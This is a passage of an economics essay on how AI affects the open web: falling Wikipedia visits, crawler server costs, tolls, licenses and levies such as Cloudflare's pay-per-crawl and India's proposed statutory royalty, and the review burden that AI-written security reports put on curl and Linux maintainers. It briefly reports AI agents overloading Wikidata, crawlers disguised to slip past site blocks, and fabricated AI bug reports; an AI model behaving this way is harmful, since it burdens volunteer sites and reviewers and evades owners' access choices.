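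After the US launch, average monthly visits from search engines fell by 15.7% for the English articles and by 10.8% for the German ones, whose readers mostly didn't have AI Overviews. English visits were therefore about 5.5% lower than if they had followed the German trend (0.843 ÷ 0.892 ≈ 0.945). A similar comparison with French articles gives 4.8%. The loss is roughly 100 million visits a month.

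The effect on searches that showed an overview is probably larger, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US and Google showed overviews for only some searches. The data stop in December 2024, so they miss the later spread of AI search. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports that Google disputes the study's measure of visits.

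Other figures are larger but harder to attribute to AI. According to FlowingData (2025), Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, found in 2025 that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% from the same months of 2024. Wikimedia blamed both generative AI and social media. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey in which the median publisher's visits from Google fell by 10% in a year. Neither figure has a comparison group, and the German articles show that visits can fall a lot for other reasons.

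Lost visits reduce the supply of text only if fewer people write as a result. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates in its draft plan for 2026–27 that Wikipedia has 1.5 billion monthly readers, 7.7 million donors and 273,000 editors. If a 5% fall in readers also cut donors and editors by 5%, Wikipedia would lose about 385,000 donors and 14,000 editors. The real loss would probably be smaller, because readers satisfied with a two-line summary were already less likely than others to donate or edit.

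Studies of AI's effect on how much people write online have found mixed results. Noroozian and colleagues report that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release compared with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT wasn't readily available. But Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which people commented more on Reddit after being exposed to AI Overviews, perhaps because the overviews often link to Reddit. They also cite research on ChatGPT's effect on Wikipedia, which found weaker evidence of a decline in editing than of a decline in reading.

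When someone asks a chatbot a new question instead of posting it on a public site, the public loses out because nobody else can find the answer. But a drop in public questions isn't always a loss. If people have already asked a question forty times, a chatbot that answers it saves a volunteer from answering it again.

That loss is much smaller than the cost of replacing the whole archive. Suppose the housing forum normally adds 2 million words a year and that falls by a quarter. Replacing the missing 500,000 words would cost about $1,100 at Kandpal and Raffel's rate and $400,000 at *Britannica*'s. Whichever rate is used, a payment meant to keep people writing should depend on those missing words, not on the 50 million already there.

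### Servers are rival

Khattar and Kostakis argue that Wikipedia's donors are unwittingly subsidizing companies that train AI. The argument is much stronger for Wikipedia's servers than for its articles.

In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. They attribute the growth largely to programs that collect images for AI models. Bots account for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. By these figures, a bot's page view causes about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

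Bots cost more to serve than human readers because they request pages that are less likely to be cached. Wikimedia stores copies of recently requested pages in data centers near its readers. If 1,000 people in the same region read about one footballer, the first request may have to travel to a core data center, but the local cache can answer the other 999. A bot that reads 1,000 obscure articles once each may send every request to the core. More cache space wouldn't help much if nobody requests those pages again. Crawlers also visit pages that few readers see, such as Wikimedia's bug tracker.

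Bot traffic does the most harm when demand peaks, as on the electric grid. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people streamed a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate from Wikimedia's servers. Network traffic doubled, filling some connections for about an hour and slowing page loads for some readers. Mueller and colleagues say the system should have handled the surge, but bots had already taken up some of the spare capacity.

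Wikimedia may have made the problem worse. In a comment on the article, the editor HaeB pointed out that Wikimedia had offered no bulk download of its media collection for over a decade, so a company that wanted all the images had no approved way to get them. Wikimedia's rules at the time limited bots to 25 megabits per second. If the average file were 4 megabytes, copying all 144 million files at that speed would take almost six years. Mueller replied that bots also scrape content that Wikimedia offers in bulk, because companies prefer tools that work on any website.

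Companies also collect more than they need. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* (Petrillo and Müller) says that several teams at one big company may take the same data, sometimes without the company knowing. The company has little reason to check for duplicate requests when they are free.

Wikimedia's MediaWiki page on the problem still gave the shares as 35% and 65% in March 2026. Bots' true share of page views may be higher, because some pose as people. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that better bot detection led Wikimedia to reclassify as automated much of the extra traffic it saw in May and June 2025.

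AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, have added to the load. In October 2026, Wikimedia said that agents operated by OpenAI had sent its servers millions of requests, including hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, its database of facts. It said the traffic may have contributed to an outage in May, when half of outside queries timed out (Novaknown, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill*, 2026). The agents may not have been the only cause. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026) lists among Wikimedia's goals for the year replacing Wikidata's query software with something more robust and halving the time its reliability engineers spend fighting scrapers.

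None of these figures gives the cost in dollars, and 65% of expensive traffic doesn't mean 65% of the budget. The right measure is the incremental cost of AI bots, excluding the bots that search engines and archives run. Suppose a site spends $1 million a year on servers and engineers. AI bots send it 5 billion requests a year, and without them it would save $250,000. Those requests cost an average of $50 per million. If a chatbot fetches five pages to answer the tenant's question, it adds about 0.025 cents to the site's costs.

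A cost that small per answer can still add up for a volunteer-run site, and it grows with use. A company can train a model on one copy of a page and answer any number of questions, but a chatbot that looks things up sends new requests each time. On the websites in one security company's data, scrapers collecting material for immediate use sent seven times as much traffic in 2025 as in 2024, while traffic from training crawlers slightly more than doubled, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*.

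## Choosing between tolls, licenses and levies for data

A site owner who wants money from AI companies can charge their crawlers a toll for each page, sell the companies a license, or sue. A government can also set one price for everyone by law. The choice affects who gets paid, because a toll goes to whoever runs the server and a copyright royalty goes to whoever owns the text. On a volunteer forum, those are rarely the same person.

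### Tolls on crawlers

For decades, website owners could only request that crawlers stay out, by listing forbidden pages in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary. To charge a toll, an owner also needs a way to identify the crawler, quote a price and block access.

Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, built such a system in 2025. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) explains the steps, which would look like this if a crawler wanted a page from the housing forum:

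1. The crawler signs its request with a secret digital key. Cloudflare checks the signature against a public key that the crawler's operator has registered, so no other bot can pass itself off as this one.
2. The forum's owner has already decided whether to admit that crawler free, charge it or block it. If the owner charges, Cloudflare withholds the page and returns the code 402, "Payment Required", with a price of, say, 1 cent.
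3. The crawler asks again and agrees to pay. (It can also state a maximum in its first request. If its maximum is 5 cents, it gets the page at once and still pays only 1 cent.)
4. Cloudflare delivers the page and records the sale. It later adds up all the sales, bills the crawler's operator and pays the forum's owner.

The last step keeps the system cheap to run. A card payment typically costs about 30 cents plus a percentage, so collecting one-cent charges individually by card would cost more than it raised.

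The price of 1 cent a page comes from an example in Cloudflare's *Crawl pages*, a guide for crawler operators. It is far more than a page costs to serve. In the previous section's example, AI bots cost a site $50 per million requests, while a 1-cent toll would bring in $10,000. A company that collected 15 trillion tokens at 1,000 tokens a page would pay $150 million, of which $750,000 would cover the cost of serving the pages. The rest would pay for the text itself. Since text is nonrival, that part of the toll would turn away some crawlers whose visits cost the site almost nothing.

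A toll meant to cover server costs should also vary with those costs. Cloudflare's original version sets one price for a whole site, so a bot pays the same for a cached page as for an uncached one, and the same at three in the morning as during a surge of readers. Virginia's flat tax on electricity has the same fault.

The biggest weakness of tolls is evasion. A signature proves the identity of a bot that signs its requests, but it doesn't help detect one that poses as an ordinary browser. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawler on sites that had barred it. Perplexity disputed this. A higher toll makes disguise more profitable and leaves companies that identify their bots paying for pages that others take for free. Site owners can use puzzles and logins to deter disguised bots, but these also annoy human readers.

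A developer may not need to visit the site to get its data. *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper from India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), points out that third parties such as Common Crawl have already copied much of the web. A toll introduced today can't cover those copies.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is an open standard that publishers and web companies launched in September 2025. A site owner adds a link in robots.txt to a machine-readable license, which may require credit, a subscription, a fee per crawl or a fee each time an AI system uses the page in an answer. RSL doesn't block crawlers that ignore the terms, so the owner still needs a company such as Cloudflare to do that, but can switch companies without rewriting the terms.

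That matters because whoever runs the tollbooth gains a lot of power. The Internet Governance Project's *Cloudflare declares content independence* (2025) describes the system as a step toward enclosing data that used to be open, with Cloudflare as the platform between buyers and sellers. Cloudflare also sets the defaults. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, says that since July 2025 Cloudflare has blocked AI training crawlers on new domains unless the owner decides otherwise. Constantin's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (2026) reported that from September 15 it would also block them by default on pages with ads. Many site owners never change the defaults, so Cloudflare in effect decides for them.

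Charges and access limits aimed at AI companies can also affect researchers and archives. In August 2025, Reddit said it would restrict the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves old web pages, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archived copies. At 1 cent a page, a graduate student who needs 100,000 forum pages would owe $1,000, although serving them would cost about $5. An owner can give researchers and archives free access, but only if it knows about them and trusts them.

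Charging per crawl can also reward waste. PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations* reports that more than half of the crawling by bots that Cloudflare considers legitimate re-fetches pages that haven't changed. In July 2026, Cloudflare announced a move toward paying for pages that help answer a question. Under Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), which entered beta testing in September, AI companies report which publishers' content they have used, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publishers.

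Under this scheme, the buyer counts its own purchases, which is an obvious problem. Payments also no longer track server costs, because a company could fetch a million pages, use ten and pay for ten. Cloudflare is separately testing a per-request charge for AI agents (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*).

Hints that tell crawlers when pages have changed may help servers more than either charge, and at a lower cost. OpenAI now pays for such hints, according to *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026). If half of all crawling is pointless, good hints could remove most of that half without putting a price on the text.

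### Negotiated licenses

Wikimedia's text is free to copy, so companies that pay for access are mostly paying for delivery. They get daily snapshots, a live feed of edits, higher request limits and staff support, according to *AI Giants Share Wikipedia’s Costs*. Google signed up in 2022, and Mistral AI and Perplexity are among the newer customers.

Deals like these are a good way to handle server costs, because a company with a good data feed has less reason to scrape. But the prices are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a company pays as much as its bots cost Wikimedia. A contract also doesn't guarantee that every team at the company will stop scraping.

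Publishers mostly sell permission to use their text. News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. Reuters put Reddit's deal with Google at about $60 million a year. That money goes to Reddit, although its users wrote the posts. Split equally among the roughly 73 million people who used the site each day at the time, it would have come to about 80 cents each per year. Book authors can get more, as when HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a book for a three-year license to an AI company.

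Large owners do well partly because every contract has a fixed cost. If a lawyer charges $1,000 to draw one up, that hardly matters in a $250 million deal. But at that rate, contracts with all 10,000 writers on the housing forum would cost $10 million, for text worth $20,000 on the market in the earlier example.

Small authors are also easy to replace. According to DPIIT, Sy Damle, a former US Copyright Office official, told Congress in 2023 that with so much training data, no individual owner could demand more than a nominal payment. A big publisher's stream of fresh news is harder to replace, and the publisher can afford to sue.

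Authors can bargain together through a collecting society, as songwriters do. Under an extended collective license, a society's deal also covers authors who never joined, unless they opt out. The US Copyright Office has suggested this as a fallback for AI training. It would save the forum's writers their $10 million in contracts, but DPIIT worries that a society that controls a whole class of works could demand an excessive price.

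### Payment after a lawsuit

The largest payment so far settled a claim over pirated books. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, federal judge William Alsup ruled that training AI models on books was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and that Anthropic could also buy printed books and scan them. He did not extend fair use to the more than 7 million copies Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites to build a permanent library. US law sets damages for infringement at $750 to $150,000 per registered work, so a trial could have ruined the company. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

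That came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, before legal fees. At $20 a copy, Anthropic could have bought them all for less than $10 million. The $3,000 therefore mostly reflects the penalty for piracy and is a poor guide to the value of training on a book. The settlement gives developers a strong reason to buy their books, but not to pay for a forum post that anyone may read free.

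It also excluded most of the 7 million copies. Many were duplicates, and a book counted only if someone had registered its copyright with the US Copyright Office in time. People who answer questions on a housing forum don't register their answers, so a similar lawsuit would do little for them.

Other judges have viewed fair use differently. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* but wrote that training without permission will be illegal in many circumstances, because AI output can flood the market for the original works. The authors who sued lost because they hadn't produced evidence of such harm. Earlier in 2025, a Delaware judge had rejected a fair use defense from Ross Intelligence, which had used a rival's legal summaries to build its own search tool.

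These trial rulings don't bind other courts, but they suggest that an American developer is fairly safe if it buys its copies and its product doesn't compete with the works it copied, and much less safe if a publisher can show lost sales. Courts rule years after the copying, so lawsuits are a slow and unpredictable way to set a price.

### India's statutory license

In December 2025, a committee of India's DPIIT published a plan to replace all these negotiations with a single payment. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) calls it probably the most comprehensive government attempt to pay for training.

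Developers could train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access, and its owner couldn't refuse. They would pay nothing until they sold a product, then a fixed percentage of its gross global revenue every year. They would also have to pay for models already on sale. A central nonprofit would collect the money and divide it among societies for music, text, film and so on, according to how much of each the developer says it used. The societies would then pay owners who had registered their works.

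The committee based the charge on revenue because it didn't think anyone could reliably measure what a particular work adds to a model. It left the rate to a government-appointed panel, which would review it every three years. It cited as precedent a case in which Indian radio stations had to pay music owners 2% of their advertising revenue.

Suppose an AI product earns $10 billion a year and pays a 2% royalty, or $200 million. Split equally among 10 million authors, that is $20 each. If checking an author's claim and sending the money costs $3 a year, each author gets $17.

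But India's plan would divide the money by works, and a society could give more to works it considers valuable. In one of the committee's illustrations, high-value works get 60% of the money, medium-value works 30% and low-value works 10%. If the 10 million authors register five works each and the society ranks them by use, the result might be:

| Works | Number | Share of royalty | Payment per work |
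|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily used | 500,000 | 60% | $240.00 |
| Moderately used | 4.5 million | 30% | $13.33 |
| Rarely used | 45 million | 10% | $0.44 |

An author with five rarely used works earns $2.22 a year, less than the $3 it costs to send the payment. The society could wait until it owed the author $20, but that would take nine years.

Measuring use is hard too. The committee suggests scoring works by their website traffic, licensing, citations, awards and social media mentions, with traffic counting for 40%. These are signs of popularity, but a repair manual may teach a model more than a famous essay. Traffic is an especially bad choice because a site that loses readers to chatbots would get a lower score, and so less compensation.

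Equal payments per work have a different flaw, since people could collect more by registering AI-written works in bulk. At the example's $4 per work, a thousand poems could bring in $4,000 a year. The committee expects tools such as watermarks and content fingerprints to catch fake and duplicate claims, but a check for duplicates would not catch a newly generated poem.

The plan's most serious problem may be that it bases the royalty on global revenue. If the company in the example earns 5% of its $10 billion in India, a $200 million royalty would take 40% of its Indian revenue, and it might leave the country. If fifty countries copied the plan at the same rate, together they would take all of the product's revenue. A 2% royalty on Indian sales would raise only $10 million from this company, but if other countries adopted the same rule, their combined royalties would not exceed 2% of its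 global revenue. A royalty on Indian sales would also still apply if the company trained its models abroad.

The Indian policy institute Takshashila (2026) argues that the plan would slow innovation and fail the creators it is meant to help. Takshashila would instead let owners of public web pages opt out of training and leave private collections to commercial licenses. An opt-out doesn't pay anyone by itself, and DPIIT's committee had already rejected one, partly because small creators may not know about it and can't tell whether developers respect it.

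The law professor Arul George Scaria objects that the committee offers no evidence that AI will reduce the supply of new works, and expects the money to go mainly to big music labels and publishers. A separate legal objection is that if training doesn't infringe copyright, the "license" is really a tax on AI developers. A radio station, by contrast, needs a license because playing a song without one infringes copyright.

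This objection gained force in July 2026, when the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an interim order against OpenAI. The judge, Amit Bansal, took the preliminary view that OpenAI's training fell under fair dealing, India's list of permitted uses of copyrighted work. He also said that having to get licenses from multiple sources would make developing a language model "economically unviable" (Thyagarajan, *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*). *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls the ruling the first Indian decision on whether such training infringes copyright.

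The judge's concern about many licenses supports the committee's plan, which would replace them with one. The view that training is already legal is a stronger objection, because if it is correct, developers would be paying for permission they don't need. Even then, India's parliament could impose the payment as a tax, as Scaria says.

ANI has appealed, arguing that Indian law provides for fair dealing and not fair use, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). The committee had promised a second paper, on the copyright status of AI output, by February 2026, but still hadn't prepared it in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

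### Europe's opt-out and the case for a levy

The European Union lets companies mine text they can lawfully access, even for profit, unless the owner opts out. An owner who opts out can ask for a fee. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, but they owe no general royalty.

According to DPIIT, two studies for the European Parliament recommended going further. One proposed a right to payment that authors couldn't sign away, administered by collecting societies. The other favored a statutory license over an opt-out, with the royalty set at the lowest level that maintains the supply of new work. In March 2026, the Parliament passed a nonbinding resolution calling for fair payment but rejecting a flat-rate global license, an idea close to what India's committee wants.

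The United Kingdom is further from a decision. Its current exception covers only noncommercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out system like the EU's, but creators objected strongly. The government's March 2026 report had no preferred option.

A British case shows how a national rule can fail to cover AI training. Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image generator, but dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in the UK. In November 2025, the High Court ruled that the finished model wasn't an infringing copy. A royalty on UK sales wouldn't have depended on where Stability trained its model.

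Many European countries already use a similar levy, adding a small charge to the price of phones, copiers or memory cards to pay authors for private copying. Collecting societies share out the money, so nobody has to find out who copied what. But the charge also falls on people who copy nothing, such as someone who fills a memory card with holiday photos. A levy on all AI revenue would likewise fall on a factory that uses AI to inspect its welds.

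### Matching the instrument to the cost

When crawlers compete with other users for server capacity, the site owner should start with the cheapest fixes, such as offering a bulk download and indicating which pages have changed. A toll can cover the crawling that remains. It should equal the cost of serving one more request, so it should be higher for uncached pages and at busy hours. Researchers and archives that take little should pay nothing. A company that needs a constant feed can buy one under a contract. A royalty on revenue fits badly because a company would owe the same amount whether its bots visited the site once or a million times.

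A levy usually supports future writing better than a toll does. Companies that disguise their crawlers also have to pay it, and the money can go to writers instead of site owners. But the money should pay for new work. At *Britannica*'s 80 cents a word, the $200 million in the example would buy 250 million new words a year, five times as many as the whole housing forum contains. Splitting the same money equally among all authors would give each of them $20, mostly for things they have already written, and few people would answer more questions about leases for that.

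A fund that paid by the word would attract AI-written filler. The fund could instead give sites grants for answers their moderators have checked, or pay reporters to cover local courts. Where AI hasn't reduced how much people write, the levy for this purpose should be zero.

The money doesn't have to come from AI companies. Pigou's argument for rewarding the lighthouse keeper works just as well if general taxes fund the reward, and they wouldn't single out a factory that uses AI to inspect welds. A special levy on AI is easier to defend if AI is causing people to write less, or if a legislature openly wants to redistribute some of the industry's profits.

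## Measuring and charging for the labor of checking AI output

Writing up a software flaw used to take days, which limited how many reports a project received. AI has removed most of that limit. Anyone can now produce a plausible report, article or song in a minute, but the recipient may still need hours to check whether it is any good. The sender rarely pays for those hours. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) lists "asymmetric effort" among the typical features of "slop", a common name for low-quality AI content. Asymmetric effort means that slop takes far less work to make than it would without AI.

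Review labor is the work of moderators, maintainers, editors and referees who must check what others submit. It is rival, like the server time that crawlers use, because an hour spent on one submission can't be spent on another.

The average cost of unpaid checking per AI output depends on how often an output reaches an unpaid checker, how much extra time it takes to check, and what that time is worth. Suppose one chatbot answer in 50 ends up on the housing forum, and a moderator spends three minutes on it instead of the one minute a human answer would take. At $30 an hour, the two extra minutes cost $1, or 2 cents per answer when averaged over all 50. The cost per answer can be tiny even when moderators at the few places that receive AI text are overwhelmed.

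### What happened at curl

Curl is probably the best-documented case. It is free software that transfers data over the internet and runs in phones, cars and printers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has 30 billion installations. In 2019 curl began paying people who reported security flaws. Stenberg writes in *The pressure* that the reward program led to 87 confirmed flaws and paid out more than $100,000. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one (Brockmeier 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

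For years, more than 15% of the reports described a real security flaw, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. In May 2025, one report described an attack on a function that didn't exist in curl and included a faked debugging session. Stenberg started asking reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned some of them, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough.

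curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Stenberg's first impression was that this might not make much difference, but later in the winter he wrote that the flood had largely dried up. Then, from about March, reports came faster than ever, and most of them were sound. By April the confirmed share was back to 15–16%, at about twice the 2025 volume, according to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*. In May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

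A team of six volunteers assesses these reports, and membership is unpaid, as Stenberg notes in *curl 8.23.0*. Companies that buy support contracts fund some maintainers, including Stenberg, to work on curl full time. In July the team took a month off from security reports. In October, Stenberg wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Accurate ones kept arriving in large numbers, and they were often repetitive and hundreds of lines long.

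When 15% of reports are confirmed, a reviewer reads about seven for each real flaw. At 5%, the reviewer reads 20. In one April week the team received seven reports and confirmed one, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. But the number of reports per flaw doesn't measure the total work. The report counts in the table below roughly follow curl's, while the hours are invented. The table assumes 10 hours for a real flaw, which also needs a fix and a public advisory, and 2 hours for any other report.

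| Year | Reports | Real flaws | Total hours | Hours per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 15 | 320 | 21 |
| 2025 | 200 | 10 | 480 | 48 |
| 2026 | 400 | 60 | 1,280 | 21 |

The team worked 960 more hours in 2026 than in 2024, although the last column makes the problem look over by then. In 2025, when most of the reports were junk, the team worked 160 more hours than in 2024. At $100 an hour, the extra work in 2026 would be worth $96,000.

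### Who gains from an accurate report

The extra work was almost all wasted in 2025, but in 2026 it led to 45 more fixes than in 2024. Each fix makes curl a little safer for all its users, because the flaws were already there and attackers can use the same AI tools to find them.

Some fixes are very valuable. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's scanner to find a flaw in curl that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file. Stenberg called it one of the project's worst flaws in a long time and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

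Others are worth very little. In November, the same scanner sent curl, which had signed up for the service, 45 supposed security flaws in a single email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were real security flaws, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote. Many of the 45 findings were theoretical problems that no user had run into.

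Minor flaws also make work for people outside the project. When curl publishes a security flaw, companies around the world check whether they need to update. If 10,000 of them spend 15 minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, about twice the team's total for the year in the table. Stenberg therefore wants to publish fewer flaws that could never hurt anyone. He can't just ignore genuine minor flaws, because a reporter can appeal to the organization that runs the public list of flaws.

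An accurate report of a serious flaw thus creates work for the reviewer but benefits users. Like Pigou's lighthouse, the reporter and the reviewer both help strangers who never paid them. Instead of charging the reporter, it would make more sense for the companies that rely on curl to pay both of them.

During the July break, curl kept supporting paying customers, which gave any worried company a reason to sign up, but none did. Stenberg concludes that companies weren't worried. Each company may instead have expected to get the fixes free once somebody else had paid for them.

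### Duplicates and the software commons

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, has had a similar flood of security reports. Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps handle them, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that the kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week. This rose to about ten a week, mostly because of AI slop, and then to between five and ten a day in early 2026. Most of the newer reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

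The kernel team also began to see duplicates every day, which had never happened before. When five people run similar AI tools on the same code, they may all report the same bug. All five reports are accurate, but the last four take up time and add little. In May 2026, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" for this reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*.

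A private mailing list makes duplicate reports worse because people can't see what others have already reported. Under new Linux kernel guidance, reporters should treat flaws found with AI as public, since several researchers often find the same one on the same day, but should keep the code that triggers the flaw private (Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*). Public reports give attackers some help, but a flaw that several people found independently probably wouldn't have stayed secret for long.

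In *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) argue that reviewers' time is like the shared pasture in Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons". Each herder gains from adding a cow, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. Similarly, a programmer gets credit for each contribution and leaves the checking to others. In an earlier study, they analyzed 1,154 posts from 15 discussion threads on Reddit and Hacker News, a programmers' forum. One team described 30 proposed code changes a day for six reviewers.

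The study looked only at posts in which developers used the phrase "AI slop", so most of the writers probably already had a complaint. It is good evidence of how the burden arises, but not of how common it is. Baltes and colleagues also count wordiness in accurate reports as slop, while Stenberg reserves the word for content that is wrong or misleading, though they agree that the extra length wastes time.

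Other evidence suggests the problem was uneven at first. Over the year before curl ended its rewards, reports to comparable open-source programs, such as those for Ruby and Node, stayed flat or fell slightly. In a poll that Stenberg described as unscientific, maintainers of more than two dozen projects, including Firefox and Python, told him that by April 2026 they too were seeing more and better reports.

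Unlike Hardin's herders, reviewers can also stop accepting reports for a month, as the curl project did. This protects the maintainers, but real flaws go unreported in the meantime. Baltes and colleagues prefer the approach of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied communities that managed shared resources by setting and enforcing their own rules.

### Platforms that profit and platforms that only pay

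Unlike curl, a social media company that pays its moderators and sells ads next to AI videos both bears most of the cost of checking and collects the revenue, so to that extent the checking is an ordinary business expense. Li and Banks (2026) argue in *Defective, Amplified, Contested* that the big platforms fund slop. TikTok, for example, rewards creators mainly for views, and several platforms build their own AI video tools. One AI-made soap opera about cats drew 186.5 million views.

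Those views support the argument by Kommers and colleagues that such content meets real demand. They argue that people want more content than humans can supply, especially on subjects whose audience is too small to justify the cost of making it by hand. A cat video that no studio would have made still benefits the people who enjoy it, even if critics dislike it. But views can exaggerate demand when bots inflate them or when an algorithm keeps showing people what they would rather avoid. Security teams, unlike people watching cat videos, don't choose to read made-up reports for enjoyment.

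A profitable platform can still leave some of the checking to people it doesn't pay. Viewers have to work out whether a video is real, and volunteers moderate many forums while the company sells the ads. Only this unpaid checking belongs among AI's unpaid costs.

Most figures for large platforms measure content rather than labor. Li and Banks, for example, cite Spotify's removal of 75 million "spammy" tracks. This took little human time if software caught nearly all of them, but would have taken 625,000 hours if a person had listened to each for 30 seconds.

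Wikipedia and research archives have no ad revenue to offset the cost of checking. In August 2025, Wikipedia's editors agreed to let administrators delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it showed clear signs of AI text that nobody had checked. That October, the computer science section of arXiv, which posts research papers before peer review, stopped accepting survey and opinion papers unless they had already passed peer review elsewhere. AI had made such papers easy to write, and hundreds of surveys were arriving each month. These rules are a sign that volunteers are overloaded, but estimating the cost would also require data on the hours they spend.

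The most serious checking work involves images of child abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts assess such material, found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. When investigators try to identify a child who doesn't exist, they have less time to help real children.

A large count of AI-linked child abuse reports can also mislead. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than a million such reports in 2025. Bloomberg reported that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found abuse material in data it had gathered to train AI, so most of the reports weren't about AI-made images. A fee would be the wrong response whatever the true number of those images is. A corrective charge suits an activity that is worth allowing when its benefits exceed its costs, and making child abuse images should be illegal.

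### Comparing the remedies

For submissions that are legal but costly to check, projects and governments have several options:

| Remedy | Who could run it | Works best against |
|---|---|---|
| Ending rewards | The project that pays them | People who submit junk for money |
| Caps on open submissions | The project, with tools from its hosting site | A few very active accounts |
| Proof requirements | The project, with automated tests | Invented claims |
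| Refundable deposits | A reporting platform | Careless guesses |
| Entry fees | A reporting platform | Bulk submissions |
| Exclusion from royalty pools | A streaming service or collecting society | Mass uploads for payouts |
| Charge on AI developers | A government, through a fund for reviewers | A shortage of paid reviewers |

Ending rewards takes no administrative work. It is hard to tell how much this helped curl, because AI tools were improving at the same time and curl twice changed the website it used for reports. It clearly didn't limit the total number of reports, since curl received a record number in spring 2026, when it paid no rewards. After one of Stenberg's talks, an audience member described a 600% increase at a project that had never offered rewards.

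Caps are also simple. In June 2026, the code-hosting site GitHub began letting projects limit how many proposed changes an outsider can have open at once, according to Baltes and colleagues. A cap of three stops one person from sending 50 at once, but 50 people can still send one each. It can also delay good work. A gentler version is to spread submissions out. When Anthropic's scanner found its 45 problems, Stenberg spread them over several days so that the team could keep up.

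Requiring proof makes the sender do more of the work, which takes little effort for someone already using AI. The most useful proof is a reproducer, a script or set of steps that triggers the flaw. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page treats one as essential, on the grounds that nobody can exploit a flaw that nobody can reproduce. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, also asks people who use AI to keep reports short, test the reproducer and propose a tested fix. The team may ignore those who don't.

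This works especially well when a machine can do the first check. Proposed changes to curl's code must pass about 200 automated jobs before a person needs to look at them, and Stenberg said in January that AI slop hadn't been a problem there. But a working reproducer shows only that something happens, and a person still has to decide whether it matters. AI-written tests can also share the mistakes of the code they test, so Baltes and colleagues suggest also running them on the old code, where they should fail.

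A deposit charges people for reports that turn out to be wrong. A commenter on Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 per report and paying back $20 if the flaw is real. Someone who is 90% sure the flaw is real would expect to gain $8, while someone who is 5% sure would expect to lose $9. If 15% of reports were confirmed, the project would keep about $7 per report, far less than the $200 cost of two hours of checking in the example above. To cover that cost, the project could ask for a $200 deposit and return it in full if the flaw is real. The person who is 90% sure would then expect to lose $20, and the person who is 5% sure would expect to lose $190.

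But a student with a genuine finding may not have $200 for the deposit. The project would also have a conflict of interest, because it could keep the money by rejecting the report. An independent platform could hold the deposits, settle disputes, and refund anyone who finds an ordinary bug in good faith. That refund would have covered 41 of the 45 reports in curl's November batch.

An entry fee is nonrefundable, so people pay it for good and bad reports alike. Stenberg rejected the idea in January because taking payments from many countries is complicated, disputes and refunds would create more work, and a fee would turn away some people with real flaws to report. He allowed that curl might need one later. The case for a fee has weakened since then, because most of the reports it would now discourage are accurate.

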